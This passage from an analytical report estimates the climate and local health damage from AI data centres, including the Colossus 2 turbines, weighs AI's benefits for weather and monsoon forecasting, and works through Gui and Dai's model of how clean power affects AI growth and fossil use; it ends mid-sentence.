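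Raising the carbon value from $51 to $190 multiplies every row by almost four. Kay and colleagues' highest scenario is a little over three times their lowest, and better data on how hard data centres run could narrow that gap. Better data would do less to settle the carbon value, because the choice of discount rate is partly an ethical judgement about how much people alive today owe to those born later. The emissions estimates may also change, since they come from the March 2026 version of the Dallas Fed paper, and in October Kay and colleagues replaced the model with one in which 23 regions trade electricity.

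### Local air pollution

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, and burning either coal or gas releases nitrogen oxides. In the air, both gases help form fine particles known as PM2.5, which are small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood. These particles account for most deaths from outdoor air pollution. They can travel hundreds of kilometres but disappear within days or weeks, so they harm people who are alive now and mostly live in the same part of the world as the power plant. The estimated damage therefore depends mainly on how many people live downwind and how society values a small change in their risk of dying, and hardly at all on the discount rate.

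If a county of a million people has 10,000 deaths a year and power plants raise its average PM2.5 level by 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre, the number of extra deaths each year is 10,000 × (1 − e^(−β × 0.05)), where β measures how strongly particles affect mortality. EPA's screening model, COBRA, uses a low β of 0.00639 and a high one of 0.01133, which give about three and six extra deaths. Economists multiply these deaths by the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. Muller uses about $10 million, so the county's damage would be $30 million to $60 million a year.

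Other researchers have found roughly the same number of deaths nationwide. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used COBRA and average grid emissions to estimate 433 deaths in 2023. *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined a model of how power plants respond to demand with a detailed model of atmospheric chemistry, and estimated 513 deaths from PM2.5 and another 137 from ozone in the same year. The effects were strongest in the Midwest, where coal plants meet much of the extra demand and ammonia from farms helps particles form. Muller's $4.6 billion for 2025 corresponds to about 460 deaths at $10 million each.

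The estimates differ more in dollars than in deaths. Han and colleagues put the health cost at $6.7 billion in 2023, or $38 per MWh, about twice Muller's $18. They count asthma and other illnesses as well as deaths, include backup generators, and assign a higher dollar value to each death. Their tool also relies on emission projections that include only the regulations in force by May 2018, whereas Muller used 2025 data for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Muller's figure is therefore the better guide to the current grid, though it leaves out illness and ozone.

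Han and colleagues project a health cost of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion in 2028, and the upper figure has attracted attention and criticism. The blogger Masley argues that the paper is easy to misread as evidence of a serious national problem. He puts US deaths from outdoor air pollution at about 83,000 a year. Data centres caused about 0.5% of that total in 2023 by Han and colleagues' estimate, or 0.8% by Chen and colleagues'. Han and colleagues also describe the national effect as modest, and calculate that data centres caused 1.3% of the health damage from fuel burned in American power plants, factories and buildings in 2023. Their 2028 projection depends on data centres using up to 580 TWh, more than twice Muller's figure for 2025.

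Masley also finds it surprising that backup diesel generators in Virginia could cause $220 million to $300 million of harm a year, some of it as far away as Long Island. The distance is plausible, since particles travel that far. The dollar estimate assumes that the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. They emitted about 7% in 2023, which would reduce the harm to between $150 million and $210 million.

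Masley accepts that data centres can do serious local harm, especially when they run their own gas turbines. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, studied the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. They found from satellite measurements that nitrogen dioxide within five kilometres was about 50% higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of the previous two years. The increase was the most unusual among 656 urban locations since 2020. It grew as the company added turbines, and it spread downwind. About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Most are Black, and two-thirds live across the state line in Tennessee.

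Qiang and colleagues used an inventory of the turbines to estimate that the pollution causes 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million, and that more than 80% of the harm falls outside Mississippi, which authorised the turbines. The estimate covers only particles formed from nitrogen oxides, so it omits ozone, soot and childhood asthma. Using results from a newer study of air pollution and mortality would raise the estimate to 8.5 deaths a year. Nearly all the harm comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a device that removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The device prevents about $1.50 of damage for every dollar it costs if it is fitted to a new turbine and used for 30 years, but it prevents less damage than it costs during one temporary stay, the period that matters under Mississippi's rules.

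Sites near big cities can do more damage for their size. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers* reports an estimate of $53 million to $99 million a year in damage from one data centre with gas turbines in Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington. The researcher, Michael Cork, worked on the estimate with a local environmental group that takes part in disputes over such projects.

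Climate damage is still probably the larger harm at Colossus 2. Qiang and colleagues' emission figures imply that the turbines generate about 590 megawatts on average. Even at the 0.4 tonnes per MWh of an efficient gas plant, they would release around 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At $190 a tonne, the annual damage is about $400 million, eight times the estimated health damage. At $51 a tonne, it is about $105 million. But a device on the exhaust can remove most of the nitrogen oxides, though not the carbon dioxide, so regulators could deal with most of the local harm without changing the fuel.

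Cutting carbon emissions can raise the health costs of local pollution. Han and colleagues simulated shifting computing work among one technology company's 13 American data-centre locations. Minimising carbon emissions reduced them by 7% but raised health costs by 3%, because some low-carbon locations draw power from plants upwind of large populations. Minimising health costs instead reduced those costs by 26% and left carbon emissions almost unchanged.

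### How much of the damage comes from AI

Muller attributes $3.7 billion of the $24.6 billion to AI and compares that figure with AI's possible economic gains. He assumes that AI uses 15% of data-centre electricity, which is the IEA's worldwide share for 2024, and applies that share to a 2025 American total that includes cryptocurrency mines. Without the mines, the total is $19.5 billion, and 15% of that is $2.9 billion.

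The share itself is probably too low. Gartner's figure of roughly 20% for 2025 would give $3.9 billion, close to Muller's result because the two errors nearly cancel. De Vries-Gao's upper estimate of 49% would give $9.5 billion. A share of one third, the working estimate for 2026, would give $6.5 billion, or only $2.6 billion at $50 a tonne, before counting any growth in data centres since 2025. All these figures assume that AI runs on the average grid mix, which understates the local harm from sites like Colossus 2 that run gas turbines without pollution controls.

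## How much climate damage can AI help people avoid?

AI already helps people avoid some losses from bad weather, mainly through better forecasts, and this could offset part of the climate damage from AI's electricity use. Two economic models compare these effects. One assumes that AI can cut climate damage by up to 15%, the other by up to 42%, and both figures are based more on judgement than measurement. Both models also tie the savings to the growth of AI as a whole, but the best evidence of savings comes from small, specialised systems that use very little electricity.

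### From a better forecast to a smaller loss

A forecast prevents damage only if someone turns it into a warning that reaches people who believe it and can act on it. Suppose that moving belongings upstairs before a flood saves a household $500. If forecasters predict 80% of floods, warnings reach 60% of households, 70% of those believe them and half of those can act, the average saving is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × $500, or $84 per household per flood. Predicting 90% of floods would raise the saving to about $95. Still predicting 80% but getting the warnings to 90% of households would raise it to $126.

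Real warnings fail at each of these steps. More than 180 people died in the German floods of July 2021, although Europe's flood-forecasting service had alerted the national authorities days earlier. In May 2026 India's weather service forecast that the monsoon would reach the southern state of Kerala by 26 May, five days early, but the season brought delays and erratic June rain. *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) argues that weak local advice and a lack of irrigation made these conditions harder for small farmers. A farmer who knows that rain will be late can postpone sowing, but needs irrigation to save a crop already in the ground.

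Money can give people some of the means they lack to act on a forecast. In 2020, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to households in Bangladesh when forecasters predicted severe flooding. The economist Ashley Pople and colleagues later found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating than similar households that had received nothing.

### What AI forecasts have achieved so far

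A conventional weather forecast uses a supercomputer to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather to predict conditions a few hours ahead, then repeats the prediction until it reaches the day being forecast. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their model, GraphCast, was more accurate than Europe's leading conventional model on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its conventional one since February 2025. India's weather service launched an AI model for monsoon forecasts in May 2026 (Mukherjee 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*).

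AI has also improved flood forecasts for rivers without gauges, which are common in poor countries. Forecasters normally adjust a river model using years of measurements from that river. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google instead trained a single AI model on records from 5,680 gauges so it could learn how rain and terrain affect river flow in general. They tested it on rivers whose records they had held back. In *Nature* in 2024, they reported that its predictions of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates. Google publishes the forecasts for more than 80 countries. The study did not measure how much people gain from the extra five days.

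A trial in the Indian state of Telangana gives better evidence about what people do with a forecast. The average farm there covers one hectare, and the monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain, according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages to receive an early forecast of the monsoon's start, insurance, or neither. They explain that without a forecast, farmers invest too little in fertiliser, labour and high-yielding crops because they cannot tell whether the season will be good or bad. The forecast changed farmers' expectations and how much land they planted. Farmers who learned that the season would be worse than they had expected planted substantially less land and spent less on some supplies, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*.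 The forecast came from a climate research institute in Potsdam and did not use the new AI weather models, so the trial shows the value of early information, whatever method produces it.

AI models contributed to a much larger programme in 2025, when India's agriculture ministry sent weekly monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, describe how they built the forecasts. Each forecast covered an area roughly 200 kilometres across and gave the probability that lasting rain would start there in each of the next four weeks.

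The team wanted the forecasts to improve on what farmers already knew. In one region, past records alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June, but a farmer who can see that it has not yet begun should put the chance at 42%. More than a week ahead, the AI models alone did not reliably beat such expectations. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined two of the models with a statistical model of farmers' expectations, based on 124 years of rain-gauge data. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the combination's error one week ahead was about 15% lower than that of the farmers' expectations, by a standard measure. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted for four weeks.

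The combined forecast was about as accurate in 2025 as in a normal year, even though the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. But in seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had started before the first message went out.

*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank finding that AI forecasts saved small farmers in Telangana up to $560, though the typical saving could be much smaller.

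### What accuracy is worth

A farmer's profit in a single season is a poor measure of a forecast's value. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely and buys drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield. If it rains after all, the farmer earns less than a neighbour who ignored the forecast, even though the precaution was sensible. They recommend testing whether farmers change their decisions, which is easier to measure. If farmers understand the forecast, a change in their decisions is enough to show that it helps them.

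Economists can estimate the value of forecasts in lives and money when they have records of many forecasts and their outcomes. In 2023, Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine compared 12 years of American temperature forecasts with deaths and estimated that making the forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year. Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik found that improvements in forecasting since 2007 had cut the total cost of a major US hurricane by 19%, or $5 billion on average. If AI improves accuracy by similar amounts, the benefits could be large.

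Only part of that benefit would count as avoided climate damage. Shrader and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the value of better temperature forecasts to coping with climate change. The rest came from protecting people against heat and cold that would occur even without climate change, which is a benefit of AI but does not reduce the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

### The 15% in Gui and Dai's model

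Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, express adaptation with a simple formula:

Climate damage = (1 − bx) × (d₀ + E)

Here d₀ is the stock of emissions without AI, E is the emissions that AI adds, and x is AI capability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most capable AI that current methods can produce. The parameter b is the share of damage that the most capable AI prevents. Gui and Dai set it at 0.15, so AI cuts damage by 15% at x = 1 and by 7.5% at x = 0.5. They focus on adaptation because they consider its benefits quicker and easier to observe than AI's effect on emissions.

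The 15% comes from Deloitte's *AI for infrastructure resilience* (2025). The consulting firm projected that natural disasters will cause $460 billion of direct damage to infrastructure in an average year by 2050. It then rated how much AI could help with planning for each type of disaster and with responding to it. A "low" rating meant a 2.5% reduction in damage, "medium" meant 10% and "high" meant 20%.

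| Disaster | Annual damage in 2050 without AI | Cut from better planning | Cut from better response | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | $260 billion | 10% | 2.5% | $32 billion |
| Floods | $100 billion | 10% | 10% | $21 billion |
| Earthquakes | $50 billion | 10% | 2.5% | $6 billion |
| Wildfires | $23 billion | 10% | 20% | $7 billion |
| Droughts | $21 billion | 2.5% | 2.5% | $1 billion |
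| Extreme temperatures | $5 billion | 2.5% | 2.5% | $1 billion |

The savings add up to roughly $70 billion, or 15% of the damage. The percentages are rough, since Deloitte took the 20% from a case study of early bushfire detection in Australia, and the 2.5% is the midpoint between zero and 5%. Deloitte also counts some sensors and computer simulations of buildings and cities as AI, because it considers the boundary unimportant for its purpose. Its total includes earthquakes, which are unrelated to the climate, but the saving would still be about 15% without them.

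Deloitte applied the percentage only to direct damage to infrastructure, but Gui and Dai apply it to all climate damage. The share that AI can help avoid could be higher or lower for other kinds of damage. Deloitte left out deaths, which early warnings can often prevent even when they cannot save buildings. It also left out lost species and other harms that a forecast can do little about.

The evidence that more capable AI would prevent more damage is weaker still. Deloitte suggested that improved AI could raise its estimated savings above $110 billion a year, but did not otherwise estimate how they vary with capability. Gui and Dai measure capability with MMMU, a test of university-level questions that combine text and images, and their model assumes that an AI system with a higher score prevents more storm damage. They call their numerical case study an illustration rather than a measurement,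 and the 15% is best read that way.

### How Ye, Tol and Wang estimate adaptation

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI to DICE, the climate-economy model that Barrage and Nordhaus updated. In the standard version, the share of world output lost to warming is 0.003467 × T², where T is the temperature rise in degrees Celsius. A rise of 3°C therefore costs 3.12% of output. Ye and colleagues multiply that loss by a factor that falls as AI grows:

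Loss = [0.58 + 0.42 × (K₀ / K)^0.1736] × 0.003467 × T²

K is the value of the world's AI capital, such as data centres and chips, and K₀ is its value in 2020, $0.95 trillion. When K equals K₀, the factor is 1 and AI prevents no climate damage. As K grows without limit, the factor approaches 0.58, and the loss at 3°C falls toward 1.81% of output.

| AI capital | Share of AI's potential reached | Loss at 3°C |
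|---|---|---|
| $0.95 trillion (2020) | 0% | 3.12% of output |
| $1.9 trillion | 11% | 2.97% |
| $51.5 trillion (2050 in the model) | 50% | 2.46% |
| $103 trillion | 56% | 2.39% |
| No limit | 100% | 1.81% |

Ye and colleagues derived the 0.42 from a list of 17 kinds of climate damage. They assumed that unlimited AI would halve the damage in ten of them, including farming, water supply, health and coastal defence, and would not reduce it in the other seven, such as tourism and wetlands. They chose the ten based on a review of research, but the halving is their own assumption. About half of the total reduction comes from two categories, health and a broad group called "other markets".

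With a shorter list of categories where AI can help, the lowest possible loss is 2.33% of output, and with a longer list it is 1.56%. This range covers uncertainty about which categories AI can help with, but not about how much damage it can prevent in each. If AI could prevent only a quarter of the damage in the ten categories, the lowest possible loss would be about 2.5%.

The exponent, 0.1736, determines how quickly the benefits arrive. Ye and colleagues assumed that AI would reach half its potential by 2050, when the model has $51.5 trillion of AI capital, and chose the exponent to match. Under these assumptions, AI prevents 21% of climate damage in 2050, more than Gui and Dai allow even for the most capable AI.

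### Does adaptation need frontier AI?

Both models assume that AI protects people better as the whole industry grows. But the systems behind the measured successes are tiny compared with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. GraphCast's developers trained it in about four weeks on 32 specialised chips. Even at 500 watts per chip, a high estimate, the training would have used about 11 megawatt-hours, roughly what one American home uses in a year. Gui and Dai cite an estimate that training one leading general model can take as much energy as thousands of homes use in a year.

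Running a weather model takes even less energy. GraphCast can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. Making 50 versions of the forecast four times a day would use about 600 kilowatt-hours a year, on the same assumption about power. A 100-megawatt data centre uses that much in less than half a minute. These figures leave out the energy used by the satellites, weather stations and conventional computer models that supply the data, but weather services need most of those anyway.

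The Indian monsoon programme also relied on small systems. Its developers chose from six global models that were either open-source or provided public data, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). They then made the forecasts more useful with a statistical method and past rainfall records rather than a larger AI model. In the report Kulkarni describes, the World Bank urges developing countries to adopt small, low-cost AI tools quickly. According to Deloitte, an advanced custom system, such as one that predicts when equipment will fail, costs $500,000 or more, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier data centre.

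Supporters of frontier AI can reply that forecasting is only part of adaptation. Deloitte attributes 64% of its projected savings to planning, such as designing drains and buildings for future storms. A general model could help engineers compare designs, or help a town without specialists prepare a flood plan. It could also speed up research on better weather models, crops and building materials. These benefits are plausible, and they may well grow with capability because they depend on reasoning about many subjects. But there is far less evidence for them than for the benefits of forecasting.

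General models can also help deliver warnings, a step at which many warnings fail. *When El Niño stops being a probability* (Amarnath, 2026) describes SukhaRakshak AI, which gives farmers in Maharashtra, India, drought advice in several languages. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes similar tools that give advice on weather, pests and crops through basic smartphones. The World Bank calls this "small AI", which suggests that the work does not need a frontier model. Developers often use large models to train small ones, so frontier research may have made some of these tools possible. Even then, one large model could support many small ones, and most of AI's electricity would still go to other uses.

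### The benefit of one more unit of AI

Whether to build another data centre depends on how much extra climate damage it would prevent. AI's total contribution to adaptation is a poor guide to that extra benefit, because the cheapest and most useful applications tend to come first.

Both models include some of this effect. Gui and Dai assume that each step up in capability prevents the same amount of damage but takes more electricity than the one before. In their calibration, electricity use is proportional to capability raised to the power of 2.467. AI that uses half as much electricity as the most capable AI therefore has about 75% of that AI's capability, and prevents 11% of climate damage instead of 15%.

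Returns fall much faster under the formula Ye and colleagues use. At 3°C of warming and today's world output of roughly $110 trillion, doubling AI capital from its 2020 level costs $0.95 trillion and prevents about $160 billion of damage a year. Doubling it from its 2050 level costs $51.5 trillion and prevents about $80 billion a year, a return of less than 0.2%. AI's other benefits would have to cover almost all the cost of an investment that large.

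The extra benefit could be smaller than either formula implies, because a lack of computing power is often not what holds adaptation back. Deloitte lists poor data, high upfront costs, outdated equipment, a lack of skilled staff and distrust of the technology as obstacles to using AI for infrastructure. Another data centre would do little about most of these. It would help more if it ran research or planning tools that nobody could otherwise afford, or if competition among AI companies made such tools cheaper. In both models, all computing helps prevent climate damage, even when it generates advertisements or videos.

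## What is clean capacity worth when it also allows more capable AI?

Extra clean capacity can replace fossil power that AI already uses (a composition effect) or run AI that would not otherwise exist (a scale effect). A single megawatt-hour cannot do both, so its value depends on which one it does. Gui and Dai built their model to work this out. Under some conditions in the model, a small increase in clean power leads to a large increase in fossil power.

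### The parts of the model

A single developer represents the whole AI industry and chooses how capable to make its AI. Greater capability earns more revenue but takes more electricity. The developer can buy clean power, which is cheap but limited, or fossil power, which costs more but is unlimited. Gui and Dai justify this contrast by noting that clean projects need sites, grid connections and storage, which take years, whereas existing fossil plants can raise output quickly. The developer therefore buys all the clean power it can get and uses fossil power for the rest of its demand.

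The table lists the symbols, with round numbers for a worked example. Only the 15% adaptation figure comes from Gui and Dai's case study, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | AI capability, from 0 to 1 (the frontier) | The developer chooses |
| k·x^(1+α) | Electricity the AI needs in a year | k = 100 TWh, α = 1 |
| θ·x^λ | What the market pays for the AI in a year | θ = $8 billion, λ = 1 or 3 |
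| y | Clean energy available to AI in a year | Varies |
| c_r, c_f | Cost of clean and fossil power | $50 and $100 per MWh |
| e_f | Emissions from fossil power | 0.4 tonnes per MWh |
| d₀ | Stock of emissions without AI | 1,000 million tonnes |
| b | Share of climate damage that frontier AI prevents | 0.15 |
| ξ | Damage per tonne | $100 |
| η | Total economic gain per dollar of AI profit | 1.5 |
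| V(y) | Cost of providing the clean capacity | Left open |

Three equations connect them:

Profit = θx^λ − c_r × clean power used − c_f × fossil power used

Damage in tonnes = (1 − bx) × (d₀ + E), where E = e_f × fossil power used

Welfare = η × profit − ξ × damage − V(y)

V(y) rises faster than y because companies build on the best sites first and later projects need more transmission lines and storage. A policymaker chooses y to maximize welfare, knowing how the developer will respond. In reality, governments, utilities and technology companies all influence the amount of clean capacity, but Gui and Dai combine their choices into one decision to focus on the feedback between clean power and AI.

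The developer's response depends mainly on how fast electricity use rises with capability (set by the exponent α) and how fast revenue does (set by λ). If α is 1, doubling capability takes four times as much electricity. If λ is also 1, doubling capability only doubles revenue, so energy costs take up a growing share of revenue as the AI improves. Gui and Dai call this resource-led scaling, and it applies whenever λ is below 1 + α. If λ is 3 instead, doubling capability multiplies revenue by eight, which is an example of market-led scaling, where revenue grows at least as fast as the need for energy.

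### Resource-led scaling

With λ at 1, each extra megawatt-hour (MWh) used for AI brings in less revenue than the one before because it adds less capability. The revenue from one more MWh is $40 divided by capability, x. It falls to $100, the price of fossil power, when x reaches 0.4, so a developer with no clean power stops expanding there. AI at that level uses 100 × 0.4², or 16 TWh a year.

Adding 10 TWh of clean energy saves the developer $50 on every MWh it no longer buys from fossil plants. Its AI stays the same size, because any further AI would still have to run on fossil power at $100 per MWh and would earn less than that. All 10 TWh therefore replace fossil power, and fossil use falls from 16 TWh to 6 TWh.

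Fossil use reaches zero at 16 TWh of clean energy. Beyond that, an extra MWh of AI costs $50 instead of $100, so the developer expands whenever it gets more clean power. The developer stops at a capability of 0.8, where another MWh would earn only $50. AI then uses 64 TWh, and any clean capacity above that goes unused.

This is Gui and Dai's Proposition 2. In general, a developer that pays a price c for its last MWh chooses the capability

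f(c) = [θλ / ((1 + α)ck)]^(1/(1 + α − λ))

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. The formula gives 0.4 at the fossil price and 0.8 at the clean price. Between these two levels, capability rises just fast enough to use up the clean power.

### Market-led scaling

With λ at 3, the pattern almost reverses. Average revenue per MWh is now $80 times x, so weak AI earns very little per MWh and frontier AI earns the most. Revenue does not cover even the $50 price of clean power until x reaches 0.625, which takes 39 TWh. With less clean energy than that, the developer builds nothing, because frontier AI run mostly on fossil power would also lose money.

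With between 39 and 41 TWh of clean energy, the developer builds AI that runs entirely on clean power. It has no reason to add a little fossil power, because the next MWh of AI would earn about $77 and cost $100. But the return rises with capability, and the last MWh before the frontier earns $120. At 41 TWh of clean energy, reaching the frontier takes another 59 TWh and brings in another $5.9 billion, an average of $100 per MWh, which just covers the cost of fossil power. With slightly more clean energy, going to the frontier becomes more profitable, and AI's electricity use jumps from 41 TWh, all clean, to 100 TWh, of which 59 are fossil.

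| Clean energy available (TWh) | Resource-led: AI demand | Resource-led: fossil use | Market-led: AI demand | Market-led: fossil use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 42 | 42 | 0 | 100 | 58 |
| 64 | 64 | 0 | 100 | 36 |
| 80 | 64 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 64 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Proposition 1 describes this pattern in general terms, with one threshold where AI starts and another where it jumps to the frontier. After the jump, more clean energy no longer affects the amount of AI and only replaces fossil power, as the first 16 TWh did under resource-led scaling.

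Market-led scaling does not always produce a jump. If frontier AI were worth $12 billion instead of $8 billion, the developer would build it on fossil power alone, and every MWh of clean energy would cut emissions. If it were worth $6 billion, the developer would never find fossil power worthwhile. AI would start at about 69 TWh of clean energy and run only on clean energy up to the frontier. In this example, clean capacity triggers fossil-powered growth only when frontier AI is worth between about $6.7 billion and $10 billion. The warning that clean power can increase emissions therefore applies to AI projects that are close to paying for themselves, and much less to those profitable enough to go ahead on any power.

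### The value of one more megawatt-hour

Where the developer already uses some fossil power and its capability is fixed, another unit of clean energy replaces a unit of fossil energy. Revenue does not change. Differentiating the welfare equation with respect to y gives the net value of that unit at the frontier:

η(c_f − c_r) + ξ(1 − b)e_f − V′(y)

V′(y) is the cost of providing the extra unit. In the example, the developer saves $50 per MWh, or $75 including the wider economic gains. The fossil power would have emitted 0.4 tonnes and caused $40 of damage, but frontier AI would have prevented 15% of that, so the avoided damage is $34. The composition effect is therefore worth $109 per MWh, and the capacity is worth providing if it costs less than that on top of the $50 that the clean power costs to generate.

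Where the developer is waiting for clean power before it expands, the new energy runs new AI and replaces nothing. The value is then

η(m − c_r) + ξ·b·d₀·(dx/dy) − V′(y)

In this formula, m is the revenue from one more MWh of AI, and dx/dy is the gain in capability from one more unit of energy. The formula no longer includes the cost and emissions of fossil power. Under resource-led scaling with 36 TWh of clean energy, another MWh earns $67 and costs $50, for a profit of $17. Including the wider gains raises this to $25. The added capability also prevents $125 of climate damage, which brings the total to $150 per MWh before subtracting the cost of capacity.

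These two values rest on different evidence. Most of the $109 comes from power prices and emission rates, which analysts can look up, although the damage per tonne and the wider economic gains are uncertain. Adaptation accounts for $125 of the $150, which would fall to $25 if the extra capability did nothing to reduce climate damage. The adaptation value is also proportional to d₀. Raising d₀ tenfold, to 10,000 million tonnes, would increase it to $1,250 per MWh, even though that stock is only about a quarter of the carbon dioxide the world emits in a year. Few people would accept that figure on the evidence so far for AI's contribution to adaptation.

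Adding the $109 to the $150 would be a mistake, because a MWh that runs new AI has not replaced any fossil power. Away from the jump, each extra unit of clean energy has a composition effect, has a scale effect, or goes unused. A small addition of clean energy changes both the amount of AI and the amount of fossil power only at the jump, where it increases fossil use.

The jump from 41 to 100 TWh does not change the developer's profit, because the developer is indifferent between the two. Frontier AI prevents an extra $5.4 billion of damage from the existing stock of emissions. The additional 59 TWh of fossil power emit 23.6 million tonnes, which cause $2.0 billion of damage after adaptation. With these numbers, the jump raises welfare by $3.4 billion, but it would lower welfare if d₀ were below about 370 million tonnes.

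The welfare equation may make the jump look worse than it is, because Gui and Dai assume that AI's wider benefits grow in proportion to the developer's profit. The jump adds $5.9 billion of revenue and $5.9 billion of electricity costs, so it adds no profit and, in the model, no wider economic gain. But customers might gain a great deal from frontier AI that earns its developer almost nothing, especially if competition keeps prices low.

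### Cheaper power and the rebound effect

Economists have long studied a similar problem. When a car or an air conditioner becomes more efficient, using it costs less, so people use it more. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, define the rebound effect as the share of the expected energy saving that is lost to this extra use. If a new air conditioner should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year but saves only 9 because its owner runs it longer, the rebound is 10%. Economists call a rebound above 100% backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

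Clean power can have a rebound too, if it makes electricity for AI cheaper. The rebound is the rise in AI's electricity use divided by the clean energy added. Under resource-led scaling, adding 10 TWh of clean energy has no rebound when the developer starts with 5 TWh, and a rebound of 100% when it starts with 30 TWh. Under market-led scaling, going from 40 to 50 TWh of clean energy raises AI's electricity use by 60 TWh, a rebound of 600%.

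The rebound percentage alone is a poor measure of harm. In the resource-led example, a 100% rebound means 10 TWh of new AI with no new emissions. Gillingham and colleagues make the same point about efficiency. People who drive more because their car is cheaper to run value the extra trips, so the rebound lowers welfare only if the harm to others, such as pollution, exceeds what the drivers gain. Alfawzan and Gasim (2019) made this comparison for driving and found that the harm was larger in most cases.

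In the same comparison, growth from 16 to 64 TWh under resource-led scaling raises the developer's profit by $0.8 billion, or about $17 per extra MWh. The gain is small because the extra power goes to the least valuable uses of AI, which were not worth running when power cost $100. If cheap gas had caused this growth instead of cheap wind, each extra MWh would have done $40 of climate damage, and the expansion would have been a loss to the world unless spillovers and adaptation made up the difference.

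Gillingham and colleagues reviewed the most reliable studies of how household electricity use and driving respond to price. A 10% fall in price generally raised use by 0.5% to 4%, which implies a direct rebound of 5% to 40%, with most studies between 5% and 25%. The researchers found little support for backfire, but they warn that the effects on innovation and economic growth are poorly understood. *The Microeconomic Theory of the Rebound Effect and Its Welfare Implications* (Chan and Gillingham, 2015) also shows that calculating a rebound from price responses can give a biased answer.

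Electricity use responds far more strongly to price in Gui and Dai's equations. Under resource-led scaling, the developer's electricity use is proportional to the price raised to the power −(1 + α)/(1 + α − λ). In the example, this exponent is −2, so halving the price from $100 to $50 quadruples electricity use from 16 to 64 TWh. The exponent's magnitude is greater than 1 for any positive λ, so a 10% price cut always raises electricity use by more than 10% until AI reaches the frontier. Efficiency gains also always raise electricity use. If the electricity needed for frontier AI fell from 100 to 50 TWh, a developer on fossil power would double its consumption from 16 to 32 TWh.

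Much of this strength comes from leaving out the costs of chips, buildings and staff. Gui and Dai point out that these costs would not change which kind of scaling applies, since they are the same for clean and fossil power. But they would change the size of the response. Suppose they add $450 for every MWh the AI uses, and revenue is also higher, so that AI on fossil power still starts at 16 TWh. Switching from fossil to clean power now cuts the developer's total cost from $550 to $500 per MWh, so its electricity use rises to only 19 TWh instead of 64. Under market-led scaling, clean capacity would decide whether the developer reaches the frontier only if frontier AI were worth between $50 billion and $55 billion. Below that range nobody would build it, and above it the developer would build it on fossil power alone.

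Clean capacity can still lead to much more AI use when power is scarce. In the model, fossil power is always available at $100, but a developer waiting for a grid connection may be unable to get it at any price. Nearly all the output of a clean project built before the connection arrives would then power new AI, even if electricity is a small part of the developer's costs. The project's climate benefit would be close to zero unless the connection arrived later and the clean power then replaced fossil supply.

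There is little direct evidence on AI. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) explains that a direct rebound needs both an efficiency gain and demand that responds to it. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Meta, whose electricity use for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains because the gains encouraged new uses. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) concludes that better hardware and algorithms appear to have fuelled the growth in computing. These observations are consistent with a large rebound, but also with Koomey and Masanet's view that AI would have grown rapidly anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar developers facing different power costs.

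The same difficulty affects claims about renewables as a whole. *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains* (Welstead, 2026) describes research from the University of Sussex and Central European University which found that new renewables have been meeting rising demand, including from AI, rather than displacing fossil fuels. The renewables still prevented emissions if that demand would have risen without them, because fossil plants would otherwise have supplied it, but they prevented much less if cheap renewables caused the demand. Fossil generation could follow the same path in both cases.

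Clean-power policies also don't necessarily make power cheaper. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish efficiency gains that cost nothing from those brought about by regulation, which may raise the product's price and so weaken the rebound. A rule that made developers buy clean power at $120 instead of fossil power at $100 would likewise discourage AI growth. Gui and Dai's scale effect depends on clean power being cheaper than fossil power. Wind and solar power often are when they are available, but clean power that runs around the clock is less often cheaper.

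### How to value a clean-power project

To value a project, an analyst can compare the world with it and the world without it, and trace where its output goes. Some may replace fossil power, some may run AI that would not otherwise exist, and some may go unused. The three amounts must add up to the project's output. The value is then:

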